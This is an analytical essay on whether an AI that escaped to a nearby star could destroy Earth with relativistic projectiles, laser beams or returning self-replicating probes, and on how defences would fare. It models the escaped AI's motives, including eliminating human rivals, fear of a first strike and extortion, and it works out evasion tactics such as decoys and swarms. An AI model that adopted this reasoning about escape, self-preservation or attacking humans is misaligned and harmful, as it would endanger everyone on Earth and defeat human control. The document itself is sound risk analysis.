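Defenders can deflect a projectile instead of destroying it, because one that misses the Earth does no harm. Millidge bases much of his case for defence on this. Space is almost empty, so a projectile that strays slightly off course will probably never hit anything. Wiblin calls a projectile "cheap to deflect, expensive to launch".

Millidge also expects the defender's advantage to grow with distance. The defender has its own industry nearby, and its lasers can keep firing for as long as their star shines, while the projectile has only the propellant it carries. The attacker spends energy to cross the gap, never gets the projectile's mass back, and aims with old information. Millidge's main example uses the distance to Andromeda, which is 250,000 times greater than ten light-years, so the argument needs testing at the shorter range.

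### The size of the nudge

To miss the Earth, a projectile aimed at its centre must move sideways by one Earth radius before it arrives. Giving a projectile of mass m a sideways speed u takes a momentum of γmu. Light with energy E that strikes a perfect mirror squarely delivers a momentum of 2E/c, so the least laser energy is

E = γmuc/2.

The table applies this to the standard projectile, which carries 1.2 × 10²³ joules.

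| Time for the push to act | Sideways speed | Momentum | Least laser energy | Projectile's energy divided by laser energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 m/s | 4.6 × 10⁵ kg m/s | 7 × 10¹³ J | 1.7 billion |
| 1.5 hours | 1.15 km/s | 2.6 × 10⁹ kg m/s | 4 × 10¹⁷ J | 290,000 |

The first push has the momentum of a 20-tonne lorry at 80 km per hour. The second takes 95 megatons of light energy, which is still a tiny fraction of the energy the attacker used.

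A laser pushes a target much harder by vaporising its surface than by reflecting off it, because the escaping vapour acts like rocket exhaust. *Orbital Simulations on Deflecting Near-Earth Objects by Directed Energy* (Zhang, Walsh and colleagues, 2016) assumes a thrust of 100 micronewtons per watt, about 15,000 times the push of reflected light. In one simulation, a 20-kilowatt laser flying beside a 325-metre asteroid for 15 years moves it two Earth radii off course.

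Vaporising works less well at short notice. A sideways speed of 1.15 km per second is 2.6 km per second by the projectile's own clock, and at Zhang and colleagues' thrust the iron vapour would leave at only about 0.8 km per second. The laser would boil away nearly all of the projectile before it had moved far enough, and the vapour would still be flying towards the Earth. A more intense beam would make a faster jet but give less push per joule.

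The slug also needs a larger nudge to miss a planet than to miss the small, mobile targets Millidge recommends. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique by Space-Warfare-Analysis, objects that it takes about 10²⁰ joules to deflect a million-tonne slug sideways at 25 metres per second. The formula above gives about 9 × 10¹⁸ joules, less than a ten-millionth of the slug's energy at 0.9c. But a deflection of 25 metres per second only saves a target 100 km across. To miss the Earth, the slug would need about 1.6 km per second over the critique's 4,000 seconds.

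Moving the Earth out of the way instead is hopeless. With a year's notice, it would need the same sideways speed of 0.2 metres per second. That would give it about 1.2 × 10²³ joules of kinetic energy, which happens to be as much as the projectile carries.

### Getting the push to the projectile

The figures in the table are for a push that starts as soon as the warning arrives, but the laser's light must first travel out to the projectile. If the projectile is moving at 0.9c, the light reaches it when about 53% of the warning time is left, so the sideways speed has to be nearly twice as high.

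The direction of the push is a larger problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that a laser orbiting the Earth vaporises the side of an asteroid that faces the Earth, which pushes the asteroid directly away. A laser travelling beside the asteroid can push it in nearly any direction, but nothing humans could build would keep pace with a projectile at 0.9c.

Pushing a projectile straight back can make it miss, because the Earth is moving. If the Earth is travelling across its path, a projectile that arrives three and a half minutes late misses by one Earth radius. With a year's warning, causing that delay would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ joules of reflected light. With an hour and a half's warning, the projectile would have to lose about a third of its kinetic energy.

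Defenders could push a slug sideways by heating a slanted surface on it with a beam. *Momentum Transfer by Laser Ablation of Irregularly Shaped Space Debris* (2010) explains that vapour leaves at right angles to the surface, so a wedge recoils at an angle to the beam. *Pulsed Laser Interactions with Space Debris* (2013) adds that this also matters when the target is larger than the beam, because the laser heats only part of it. An attacker could defeat both methods by giving the slug a flat front. A beam on one edge of that front would mostly make the slug spin.

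That leaves laser stations far to one side of the projectile's path. Suppose a telescope at one of these stations sees the projectile at 300 AU, about the limit for a telescope like Webb, and the station's laser fires at once. From 5 AU to one side, the light reaches the projectile about 2.4 hours before impact, and roughly 30% of the push acts sideways. From 30 AU, almost all of the push acts sideways, but the light arrives less than half an hour before impact.

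### A target that moves

Millidge expects a projectile to make small random course changes, but thinks the defender wins anyway because its aim improves as the projectile approaches. If the projectile is travelling near the speed of light, the aim improves very late. When a beam fired from the Earth reaches a projectile travelling at 0.9c, the defender has aimed it using light that left the projectile when it was 19 times further from the Earth.

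The station 5 AU to one side has a picture of the projectile that is about 44 hours old when the beam arrives. If the projectile has changed its sideways speed by one metre per second in that time, it is up to 160 km from its predicted position but still on course for the Earth. An ion engine could make this change with less than 80 kg of propellant.

The defender would have to light the whole circle, 160 km in radius, to be sure of hitting a slug five metres wide. With reflected light, that would take about 22,000 times the projectile's own energy. Even if vaporising the surface were 15,000 times as effective as reflecting light, the defender would need about one and a half times the projectile's energy and would lose its energy advantage. The circle shrinks as the projectile approaches, but the push also has less time to act.

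A year's warning would hardly help lasers. By the time their light met the projectile, nearly half a light-year away, the picture used to aim them would be nine and a half years old. A sideways drift of one millimetre per second over that time would put the projectile 300 km from its expected position. The warning would be more useful for placing interceptors and sheltering people.

Wiblin expects lasers to damage the projectile's sensors as well as push it, but the projectile could protect its camera with a shutter. The camera could fix the Earth's position well enough about three days before impact, when the projectile is still beyond the reach of a telescope like Webb, and the shutter could then close. Accelerometers inside would measure any later push, and the thrusters could cancel it. Cancelling the 0.2 metres per second would take an ion engine about 15 kg of propellant. Cancelling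 the 1.15 km per second would be much harder, because ion engines are too weak to do it in an hour and a half and chemical rockets would use up more than 40% of the projectile's mass.

### Something in the way

Interceptors avoid most of these problems because the projectile supplies the energy. A kilogram of any material releases 28 megatons when the standard projectile hits it at 0.9c, even if the material was almost stationary.

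If interceptors break up the slug, the pieces keep going. Lubin and Cohen calculate that the atmosphere can absorb an asteroid up to about one km across if it is first broken into pieces smaller than 15 metres. With anything larger, most of the debris must miss the Earth. At the speed and density they use, an asteroid one km across carries about 65,000 megatons, a 430th of the standard projectile's energy. As a rough rule, no more than a 430th of the projectile's debris should reach the Earth, so the debris must spread to a radius of about 130,000 km before it arrives.

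The table gives the mass the projectile would have to hit to spread that far. It also gives the amount of dust needed to put that mass in the projectile's way, both for dust covering every path from one star to the Earth and for dust covering only the space within 10 km of a known path.

| Distance from the Earth | Time to impact | Mass in the projectile's way | Dust across the Earth's full width | Dust within 10 km of a known path |
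|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 9 minutes | 1.3 kg | 6.5 billion tonnes | 16,000 tonnes |
| 10 AU | 1.5 hours | 13 g | 65 million tonnes | 160 tonnes |
| 100 AU | 15 hours | 0.2 g | 1 million tonnes | 2.4 tonnes |

These masses are minimums because they assume that the energy spreads evenly through the iron. Much of the energy would actually go into the front of the slug, and the back might survive in large pieces. No experiment has come close to reproducing such a collision.

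Wiblin suggests that defenders lay thin "minefields" of dust, which would slow projectiles and make them visible. Semyonov counts damage from interstellar dust among the most serious problems for any relativistic flight, but a useful screen at 10 AU would need about 1,300 times as much dust per square metre as a projectile meets in ten light-years of flight.

Keeping a screen in place would also be hard, since the Earth moves 30 km every second and the screen would have to move with it. Military planners have a similar idea for stopping hypersonic missiles in the air. The National Interest's *Could Dust Defend Against Hypersonic Weapons?* describes a cloud of particles that wears a missile down through many small impacts, but works only for minutes before the particles fall or disperse. In space, defenders could wait until they saw the projectile before releasing dust. A cloud expanding at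 1 km per second in every direction would be as wide as the Earth in about 1.8 hours.

An attacker could send a shield ahead of its projectile. Centauri Dreams' *Lasers* (2012) describes a proposal for protecting starships with a shield about 100 km in front. If a grain got through, the shield would signal the ship, whose lasers could vaporise the grain or knock it aside. At 0.9c, the ship would have less than half a millisecond to react. Hoang, who studies the damage that dust does to fast spacecraft, told Universe Today that a millimetre of graphite should protect a craft at 0.2c, and that lasers could also clear dust from its path. These measures suit single grains, but a kilogram of pellets would still deliver most of its energy after a laser had turned it to gas.

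### Where the interceptors would wait

An interceptor can steer using its own sensors. One second before they meet, the sensors show the projectile as it was nine seconds earlier, so a random drift of one metre per second shifts the meeting point by only about ten metres. At 10 AU, a cloud of pellets 100 metres wide would need to weigh only about 4 kg.

But the interceptor must already be near the path. An attacker can choose the date of impact, so the possible paths from one star form a tube as wide as the Earth's orbit. An interceptor that flies at 10 km per second and has four and a half hours' notice can cover about 160,000 km to each side. Guarding the tube all the way around, 10 AU from the Earth, would take about 3,000 interceptors. Each would need to change its speed by about 2 km per second every year to avoid falling towards the Sun, which ion engines could do for about a decade.

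A ring like that would take far less energy than one standard projectile, but it would guard against only one direction. Humans would have to build it before the attack, more than a hundred times further from the Earth than any asteroid defence yet tried.

*Planetary Defense*, from the laser company Photonic Associates, argues that an interceptor has one chance per delivery while a laser can aim again. That is a fair point for asteroids, but a projectile at 0.9c crosses the last 10 AU in an hour and a half. Lasers would have little time for second shots, and a second ring of interceptors further in might be more useful.

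Lasers could still help near the path. According to *Orbital Deflection of Comets by Directed Energy* (2019), a laser that stores its energy and fires in strong bursts moves a comet further than one that fires steadily with the same total energy. Stations along the ring could fire such bursts at the projectile from the side, close enough to aim well.

### More projectiles than interceptors

A swarm would make the ring much more expensive. The attacker could split a 1,000-tonne slug into a thousand one-tonne pieces a month before impact, which would take no extra launch energy. The pieces would all cross the ring at one place, where only the two or three nearest interceptors could reach them. To stop them all, the defenders would need about a thousand interceptors at each of the 3,000 posts.

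Decoys would add to the number of objects to stop. The defenders could not safely ignore even a light one, because any object heavy enough to reach the atmosphere at 0.9c is dangerous. A few hundred decoys of 10 kg each would take up only a few tonnes of the slug's mass.

The defenders still need less energy than the attacker. A one-tonne interceptor needs about 5 × 10¹⁰ joules to reach 10 km per second, less than a billionth of the energy in a one-tonne projectile. But building, placing and replacing millions of interceptors would cost far more than the energy to move them, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

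Korhonen assumes that no defence can work every time. An attack with 4,000 standard projectiles would carry the total energy Salotti uses as his reference for human extinction. If the defenders stopped 99% of them, 40 would still arrive.

### The defence the Earth lacks

Millidge gives the defence only a small advantage between neighbouring solar systems, partly because projectiles are harder to pick out inside a galaxy. Even that advantage depends on the defender having spread-out sensors and lasers, settlements that keep moving, and backup industry.

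The calculations above give a more mixed answer. Lasers near the Earth would do badly against a projectile that makes small random course changes, even though deflecting it would take very little energy. Interceptors in deep space would do well against a few projectiles. With a large swarm, the side with more industry near the path would have the advantage, and that could be the defender if humans had spent the intervening decades building in space.

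Korhonen writes that reliable detection and defence would require advanced technology and "significant off-planet infrastructure", of which humanity has almost none today. Wiblin stresses that humanity lives on a single planet, and adds that even settling Mars and building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would leave people in a few predictable places. To hit a Mars colony as well, the attacker would have to launch one more standard projectile, which takes one more doubling of its power supply.

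### Living in more than one place

Many small settlements would make a harder target than one planet. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* similarly argues that constellations of thousands of satellites have shifted the balance in space towards the defence. An attacker would have to find and destroy many targets to achieve what one hit used to.

Having many habitats would not be enough protection against an AI with a whole star's energy. A piece of iron must weigh at least about 60 kg to survive ten light-years of dust. If the AI sent 100 kg at each of a million habitats, it would have to launch as much mass as 100 standard projectiles, which would take about seven more doublings of its power. The habitats would also have to be hard to find or hit.

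Habitats would be harder to hit if they changed orbit. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* notes that a vessel can reduce threats by following an unpredictable path. The AI's picture of a habitat would be 21 years old at impact. If the habitat randomly changed its velocity by one metre per second soon after that picture, it would end up about 670,000 km from its predicted position, and an unguided projectile or laser beam would miss. An ion engine would use only about 0.003% of the habitat's mass as propellant for each change.

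A guided projectile could look for the habitat as it approached. The habitat would have some advantage in evading it, because the projectile's clock runs slow. To match the habitat's sideways acceleration, the projectile must accelerate 5.3 times as hard, as measured on board. But the habitat would need to see the projectile coming, and a big habitat could not accelerate quickly without breaking.

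Habitats are also fragile. Nautilus reports the astrobiologist Charles Cockell's argument that a large enough hole in an airtight dome could kill thousands. A one-gram pellet at 0.9c has the energy of 28 kilotons of TNT. If the standard projectile broke into a billion such pellets, one for each square kilometre, they would cover a circle about 36,000 km across. They could destroy habitats clustered around one planet at once, but not habitats millions of kilometres apart.

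Buried shelters on the Earth would protect people from the heat. Heat takes decades to spread through 50 metres of rock, so a deep shelter would stay cool while the sky was hot, unless it lay close to the impact. The people inside would need food and power for the cold, dark years that might follow, and perhaps protection from ultraviolet light when they came out. Shelters would be most useful against one or a few projectiles, and would do little good against an attacker that could boil the oceans.

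Backups far from the Sun would protect the ability to recover. These could be small settlements, or stores of machines, seeds and records that give off hardly any heat. Millidge recommends keeping some industry cold on obscure orbits for this reason, and Korhonen expects that self-contained habitats in the outer solar system might escape a first attack. Such backups could also preserve the threat of retaliation. Recovery would be slow. In Korhonen's example, 5,000 survivors grow by 1% a year, which would take about 1,400 years to reach seven billion. He gives half that time, but that would require 2% growth.

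None of this would save the billions of people on the surface, and it might not be ready in time. Korhonen thinks humanity could have its first permanent foothold in space within 100 to 200 years, and Wiblin thinks it could almost certainly have backups on random orbits within 1,000 years. An AI that flew to a star ten light-years away at 0.1c and built there for a century could strike 211 years after leaving, and a faster one could strike before the first foothold existed.

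## Laser beams and returning self-replicating probes

A laser beam would cross ten light-years in ten years, about a year faster than the standard projectile. Dust, gas and magnetic fields would hardly affect it, and no interceptor could knock it off course. But the beam would spread out on the way and could not change course.

### How far a beam spreads

Every beam spreads because light is a wave. Waves from all parts of a laser's mirror arrive in step at the centre of the target. To one side of the centre, waves from one edge of the mirror have travelled slightly further than waves from the other edge, and at a certain distance they cancel out. That distance is the radius of the bright spot:

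r ≈ 1.22 × λL/a,

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance to the target and a the aperture, the width of the mirror or laser array. About 84% of the light lands inside the spot. The table shows the aperture that narrows the spot to the Earth's radius, for infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre.

| Distance | Aperture | Age of the attacker's picture when the beam lands |
|---|---|---|
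| 40 AU, beyond Neptune | 1.1 metres | 11 hours |
| 4.24 light-years | 7.7 km | 8.5 years |
| 10 light-years | 18 km | 20 years |
| 100 light-years | 180 km | 200 years |
| Andromeda | 4.5 million km | 5 million years |

From ten light-years, the aperture is less than twice as wide as the array that Lubin proposes for launching small probes.

Millidge's essay on war between galaxies badly underestimates the aperture needed. According to Space-Warfare-Analysis, the essay claims that apertures of about 1,000 km could focus light from Andromeda onto a spot several hundred kilometres wide. By the diffraction formula, a 1,000 km aperture would spread the light over a spot 29 million km in radius, about a fifth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A spot with a radius of 300 km would require an aperture of 96 million km, nearly 100,000 times as wide. Space-Warfare-Analysis points out the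 error but gives the required aperture as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, at least a thousand times more than its own formula gives.

None of this helps the Earth much against an AI at a nearby star, because a star ten light-years away is 250,000 times closer than Andromeda and the aperture a laser needs shrinks in proportion.

### The power of a beam

The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. A beam of the same power would use less than a billionth of a Sun-like star's output and deliver the standard projectile's energy every eight days. At 50% efficiency, the laser would need about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is slightly less than the 4 × 10¹⁷ watts needed to launch one projectile in a year at 1% efficiency, so an AI that could launch the projectile could probably also build the beam. The comparison would change if the launcher were 50% efficient, because it would then need only about a fiftieth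 of the power that the laser needs.

Doubling the sunlight would be deadly, but not immediately. A simple balance between heat received and heat radiated gives a rise of nearly 50 °C in the Earth's average temperature, before counting the extra water vapour that would trap more heat. The air and land would warm over weeks and the oceans over decades. The heating would be uneven, because the beam would be 3.7 times as strong as sunlight at the centre of the spot and fade to nothing at the edge, and it would never reach places where the AI's star does not rise.

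To kill quickly, the AI could use more power or focus the same power on a smaller spot. A laser that pushed the standard projectile up to speed would need an array about 1,000 km wide. From ten light-years, that array could focus its light on a spot 115 km in radius and heat it with some 2,500 times the strength of sunlight. Paper and dry leaves would catch fire in about a tenth of a second. The laser could sweep the spot across the whole facing side of the planet in under ten minutes. Each place would receive only as much energy as it gets from a few minutes of sunlight, but too fast for the heat to leak away. Clouds would scatter much of the light on the first pass, so the laser would have to sweep repeatedly.

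A beam powered by a whole galaxy could do far more damage. Wiblin says that 10³⁵ watts would blow the Earth apart in a few microseconds, although his own figures give about a millisecond.

### Why there would be no warning

A laser beam would reach the Earth at the same time as the light from its firing, so any warning would have to come from earlier signs, such as the heat of the AI's industry or the construction of the laser array. Those signs would be ambiguous, because an AI that wanted to send probes to other stars would build much the same array. It could then turn the array on the Earth without visible preparation.

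A mirror could protect the Earth, since the beam would come from a known direction, but the mirror would have to be in place before the beam arrived. A foil as wide as the planet would weigh about 130 million tonnes at one gram per square metre. The beam would push on a foil this light with one and a half times the force of the Sun's gravity on it, so the shield would need engines or much more mass.

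### Aim, coherence and heat

Tilting an 18 km mirror so that one edge moves by 1.2 micrometres shifts the beam by one Earth radius at ten light-years. The AI must also aim at where the Earth will be. Uncertainty about the Sun's motion could make an unguided projectile miss by 500,000 km. The same uncertainty affects a beam, which cannot correct its course on the way.

The AI could instead widen the beam to cover the whole uncertain area. That would take about 6,000 times as much power, or 10²¹ watts, which is only three millionths of a Sun-like star's output. It could also sweep a narrow beam across the area. Either way, it would see the result 20 years after firing.

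All parts of the array must also emit their light in step. An average error of a fourteenth of a wavelength, or 0.07 micrometres, reduces the brightness at the centre of the spot by a fifth. Space-Warfare-Analysis argues that an array spread across a galaxy could never stay in step, because no signal can cross it fast enough. This does not apply to an array 1,000 km wide, which light crosses in three thousandths of a second. Gaps between the lasers are a bigger problem. If the lasers fill only 1% of the array's area, only about 1% of the light lands in the central spot.

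Waste heat probably determines how large the array must be. An 18 km array emitting 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts would shine about ten times as brightly as the Sun's surface, and any material would melt. Lubin's design emits at most 700 watts per square metre. At that intensity, the array would have to be nearly 16,000 km on a side, wider than the Earth. The AI would need either lasers that tolerate far more heat or an enormous array, which would be easier to see.

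### A deliberate invasion and an expansion wave

Self-replicating probes are a slower weapon than laser beams, but once they reached the solar system they could find the moving habitats that a beam from another star would miss. An escaped AI might send them back deliberately, to take the solar system or destroy what lives there. They might also arrive as part of an expansion wave, the growing region that probes settle as they spread from star to star. Such a wave could reach the Sun without any hostile purpose. From a base ten light-years away, the Sun would be one of about ten nearest star systems, so a program that sent a probe to every neighbour would send one here.

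The table gives the time from the AI's escape to a probe's return if the AI flies ten light-years, spends some years at its new star and sends the probe straight back at the same speed. It also gives the average speed of a wave that advances in hops of ten light-years. For hops of length d, a cruising speed of v and a stopover of B years, the average speed is d/(d/v + B).

| Cruising speed and stopover | Years until a probe returns | Average speed of the wave | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
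|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c, 20 years | 60 | 0.25c | 400,000 years |
| 0.1c, 100 years | 300 | 0.05c | 2 million years |
| 0.12c, 1,000 years (Freitas) | 1,167 | 0.009c | 11 million years |
| 0.01c, 100 years | 2,100 | 0.009c | 11 million years |

Freitas's stopover covers both the growth of the factory and the building of its first probe.

The AI's original planets would therefore be among the first places the wave reached, centuries or more before the probes had settled any large part of the galaxy. With a flight at 0.1c and a century of building, a projectile would still arrive sooner, striking after 211 years, while a probe would return after 300. If the wave used shorter hops and stopped at a star on the way back, the return would take a century longer.

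### Braking

A returning probe would have to slow down without help from anyone in the solar system. According to the passage of Millidge's essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), the craft must carry its braking fuel, and the launcher must accelerate that fuel as well. The mass needed for braking grows much faster with speed than Wiblin suggests in describing the equipment for slowing down as about the same amount again. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for fusion rockets, a probe that brakes from 0.5c must start with about 670 times the mass of its payload, compared with about 3.3 times from 0.1c.

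How much this matters depends on the size of the seed. A 30-gram replicator with enough fuel to stop from 0.5c would need a launch energy of 2.8 × 10¹⁷ joules, about 1/400,000 of the energy needed for the standard projectile. A 500-tonne seed would need about 40 times as much energy as the projectile. If tiny replicators are possible, sending one back would take far less energy than any other form of attack.

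Braking could also give the probe away, because the exhaust points towards the target. Wiblin calls it a giant beacon that would shine for thousands of years in a war between galaxies, but a probe travelling between stars would brake for much less time. If a 500-tonne seed braked from 0.1c over one year, and a tenth of the energy in its exhaust became visible light shining in all directions, the Rubin Observatory could see it at about 1,000 AU, some seven months before it arrived. A 30-gram seed braking in the same way would be 17 million times fainter. Rubin could detect it only within about a quarter of an AU, so it would almost certainly land unseen.

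A magnetic sail would slow the ship by dragging against interstellar gas, so the ship wouldn't need braking fuel. The critique argues that this weakens the case against invasion. But as the ship slows, the sail gives off light that Space-Warfare-Analysis lists among the signs defenders could see. The sail also has to slow the ship over a long distance, which gives defenders more time to look.

Damage could also stop a probe. A projectile can lose much of its mass and still kill, but a self-replicating probe carries the machinery to start an industry and might fail after losing a few essential parts. Wiblin thinks even a modest laser shot could break an invasion ship apart.

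### From landing to attack

To stay hidden, a probe would avoid the planets. The Kuiper belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, has many thousands of objects more than 100 km across, and far more comets orbit the Sun further out. Ice and rock would supply most of the materials the seed needed. Sunlight there is too weak to power a growing industry without very large mirrors, but hydrogen from the ice could fuel fusion reactors if the AI knew how to build them.

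The seed would then grow by doubling, as it would at any other star, but it would need only 21 doublings to divert a ten-kilometre asteroid that already passes close to the Earth, compared with 48 for the standard projectile. Space-Warfare-Analysis describes another attack, a "berserker swarm", in which one probe arrives and builds thousands of fast drones that take few resources to build, and the defenders have to stop each drone separately.

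A base in the solar system would also make lasers much better weapons. From 40 AU, a mirror just over a metre wide can keep a beam on the Earth, and one 7 km wide can focus on a spot a kilometre in radius. The attacker's information about its targets would be 11 hours old instead of 20 years old. In 11 hours, a habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second would end up only about 40 km from its expected position, too close to be safe from a beam that could search the area quickly. Wiblin calls replicators inside the defender's territory the attacker's "long game" for this reason.

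### Could replicators destroy a galactic civilisation?

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, gives the most forceful warning about self-replicating machines. Stone lists dangers that could end even a civilisation spread across the galaxy. He rates self-replicating machines at 100% for whether the danger is real and 75% for whether it would be enough to end such a civilisation, and says these figures are guesses.

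The argument borrows a scenario from the novelist Charlie Stross. One hostile civilisation sends out a single probe that copies itself, builds lasers powered by whole stars and fires on any planet that shows signs of technology. This would keep the galaxy empty of interplanetary civilisations for as long as the stars shone. Stone thinks replication makes this so dangerous, because probes that build lasers can keep spreading beyond the limited reach of a laser at one star.

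Stone argues that the risk grows with the number of independent star systems. If each of N systems has a chance p per century of releasing such machines, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 1,000 systems and a chance of one in 1,000 each, that is 63% per century. In his reply to Stone, Toby Ord supposes that each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. The risk of losing every planet then falls as people settle more planets, up to about six, and rises after that, reaching about 63% per century at a million planets. Spreading out protects people against a projectile, but it also creates more places where someone could start a disaster.

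The same list gives artificial superintelligence an 80% chance of being able to end a galactic civilisation, partly because a superintelligence could use replicators and star-powered lasers itself. Stone expects attack to beat defence in the long run. For example, nuclear weapons could destroy any country within an hour, though countries took thousands of years to build. He thinks a probe that could watch the defences and redesign itself would eventually find a weapon that beat them. Stone admits that this is a minority opinion among the people he has talked to, and that star systems might be easier to defend in the short term.

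In the comments, Lukas Finnveden responded to each item on the list. He doubts that replicators would end a galactic civilisation, because in Stross's scenario they kill civilisations that don't yet have advanced technology. An advanced civilisation could probably watch for weapons that replicators were building and destroy them in time. On superintelligence and hostile aliens, he disputes the assumption that attack beats defence. A distant attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny area, so a target that moves unpredictably is hard to hit. He puts the chance that attack has the advantage below 50%, but says that this is only one argument and that he is not very confident. He worries more about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and that no defence could stop.

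Other commenters agreed with him about replicators. One wrote that a civilisation able to build such machines could probably also build defences against them. Another thought that most of the dangers on the list either could be defended against or depend on doubtful physics. Stone answered that one could probably dismiss each danger by itself, but that the whole list makes a convincing case that at least one or two are possible. The commenter replied that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures much of a star's light, would be almost invulnerable unless physicists are badly wrong about something.

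Most of these replies assume a more capable defender than humanity is today. Finnveden points out that Stross's probes kill civilisations before they develop advanced technology, but the Earth is currently at that stage, and his argument about moving targets does not cover planets. His optimism also rests partly on having very capable AI systems early enough to find solutions, "if we solve alignment". If an AI has escaped, alignment has failed at least once, although humans may still have other AI systems they can trust. Stone has since come to think that defenders would probably have the advantage in space and that replicators might be easy to defend against, unless someone releases them into uninhabited space and lets them grow. An escaped AI would do exactly that. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, because a seed that lands in a well-watched system probably fails, while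 one that has had a century alone at another star is much harder to defend against.

### What a prepared solar system could remove

Defenders would have the best chance of stopping the base while it was small. All the power it used would end up as heat, and by rough arithmetic, a telescope like Webb could detect about 140 megawatts of it, radiated at room temperature, from 40 AU in a three-hour exposure. A base that began with one kilowatt would reach that level after about 17 doublings, four doublings before it could push the asteroid. That would give defenders four years to act if the base doubled once a year, or four months if it doubled once a month. A base with colder radiators would be harder to find.

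The telescope would also have to point at the right place. Webb would need about 20,000 years to cover the whole sky with such exposures, so the defenders would need many infrared telescopes built for surveys. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Stone quotes, thinks that even the hundred billion or so comets around the Sun are few enough for determined hunters to map and track. Doing so would require an industry spread through the solar system, which could also fight.

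An interceptor travelling at 10 km per second would need 19 years to reach a base 40 AU away. If the base doubled every year, it would grow about 500,000-fold in that time. Lasers would be much faster. Lubin's proposed array, with its 70 gigawatts of light, could heat a spot 730 metres in radius at that distance to about 600 °C. Like the Earth, the base would be vulnerable because it would sit on a body with a predictable orbit. It could bury most of its machines in the ice, but its radiators would have to face the sky, and it could not run for long without them.

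These defences work best in a system that its owners have already filled. A newcomer there would find the good sites taken, sensors nearby and an industry many doublings ahead of its own. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it, and the same reasoning applies to a single star, though the advantage is probably smaller. Humans occupy only one planet, so a probe landing in the Kuiper belt today would meet no more resistance than at an empty star. The AI would hold its new system from the start, so any probe that humans sent after it would be the newcomer.

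## Reasons for and against an attack

Once an escaped AI controlled most of a star's power, it could attack the Earth using very little of its energy. Launching the standard projectile at 1% efficiency takes about as much energy as a Sun-like star gives off in a thirtieth of a second. Whether the AI would attack therefore depends mainly on its goals and fears.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, call space wars with aliens a minuscule risk, because the two sides would have to live close together and be of similar age. In their example, the chance of an alien expansion wave arriving during the thousand years in which humanity is vulnerable is about two in a million, though their own inputs give one in two million. An escaped AI needs no such coincidence, because it comes from the Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger also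 argue that if one alien civilisation lived nearby there would probably be many others, so destroying one neighbour would not make anyone safe. This argument doesn't carry over to an escaped AI, because humanity might be its only rival within reach.

### What an attack could gain

The simplest motive for an attack is to take the solar system's matter. This motive requires a goal with no upper limit, like that of the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. An AI that wants a fixed amount of something, or wants to finish one task, probably has all it needs at its first star. Even a paperclip maximiser would have little reason to attack the Earth for its matter. The Earth holds about 0.2% of the mass of the Sun's planets, and Korhonen points out that asteroids and gas giants may be more attractive than inner planets. He adds that anyone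 able to live aboard a starship must already recycle nearly everything. A relativistic projectile would bring no matter back. It could only clear the way for probes, which the AI could instead send to thousands of undefended stars.

Removing a rival is a stronger motive. Humans or their AI systems could launch probes of their own, and whoever settles a star first probably keeps it. The AI would then lose every star that humans reached before it did. Suppose both sides send out expansion waves at the same average speed w from stars a distance d apart, and one side starts h years before the other. Far from both stars, the late side gets a share of

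s = (1 − wh/d)/2

of the stars. If the two start together, each gets half. At 0.25c, with ten light-years between them, a head start of 20 years leaves the late side with a quarter, and a head start of 40 years leaves it with nothing beyond its own system. (The formula assumes that stars lie evenly in all directions. Across the flat disc of the galaxy, the quarter becomes a third.)

An AI could therefore lose a large part of the galaxy because of a planet it has no use for. This matters to an AI with an open-ended goal and a long time horizon, but not to one that cares only about the next century or needs only a single star to satisfy its goal. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an alien AI that already controlled the region around the Earth would have to stop humans from building self-improving AI, to keep adversaries from appearing inside its territory. They also note that projectiles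 can travel faster than a wave of probes. Over ten light-years, the standard projectile takes 11 years and a wave at 0.25c takes 40.

An AI with almost any goal could fear a human first strike, because it could not pursue that goal if humans destroyed it. It would have to believe that humans could find it, could reach it, and would want to destroy it. The last is easy to believe, since humans would know that it was misaligned and had escaped. Korhonen thinks the most threatening neighbour is one that can build industry in the space around its star but cannot or will not settle other systems. Such a civilisation is vulnerable and may feel threatened by anyone else's existence. This describes both humanity in the near future and an AI in its first decades at a new star. The fear of a first strike would be weaker in an AI that had spread to many systems, and absent in one that did not care what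 happened to it after it finished its task.

An AI might have goals that concern humans directly, such as revenge or a distorted moral aim that requires people to stop doing something or to stop existing. Korhonen leaves attacks from ideology or xenophobia out of his analysis, and Millidge calls such attackers "irrational", meaning only that they would use more resources in a war than they could gain. A goal about humans can also protect them, since an AI that wants human approval, or wants to study people, has a reason not to kill them. If the AI has a concrete aim, such as ending a practice it opposes, Wiblin thinks it might get the same result with far fewer resources by negotiation or trade. Goals that value human deaths for their own sake are probably a narrow class, but an AI with such a goal would be the hardest to deter or bargain with.

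An AI would have reason to extort humanity only if it wanted something that living humans could send across light-years, such as scientific data or a promise to launch no probes. Carrying out the threat would gain it nothing unless it wanted to frighten someone else. If the AI were ten light-years away, its demand and the refusal would take 20 years in total to travel, and a projectile launched in response would take another 11.

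The AI could save time by launching the projectile and sending its demand at the same moment. The demand would arrive 1.1 years before impact. If humans surrendered at once, their signal would reach the projectile about seven months before impact, when changing its sideways speed by 0.35 metres per second would be enough to make it miss. But humans could surrender and then break their word once the projectile had passed. The demand would also give them about a year to place interceptors and dig shelters, whereas a silent attack might give them a few hours' warning or none.

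### What the AI could do instead

An AI that has just reached 4 × 10¹⁷ watts would need a full year's output for one launch. If its industry doubles every year, the same launch ten years later takes a thousandth of a year's output. The AI loses little by waiting, but waiting also gives the Earth time to grow.

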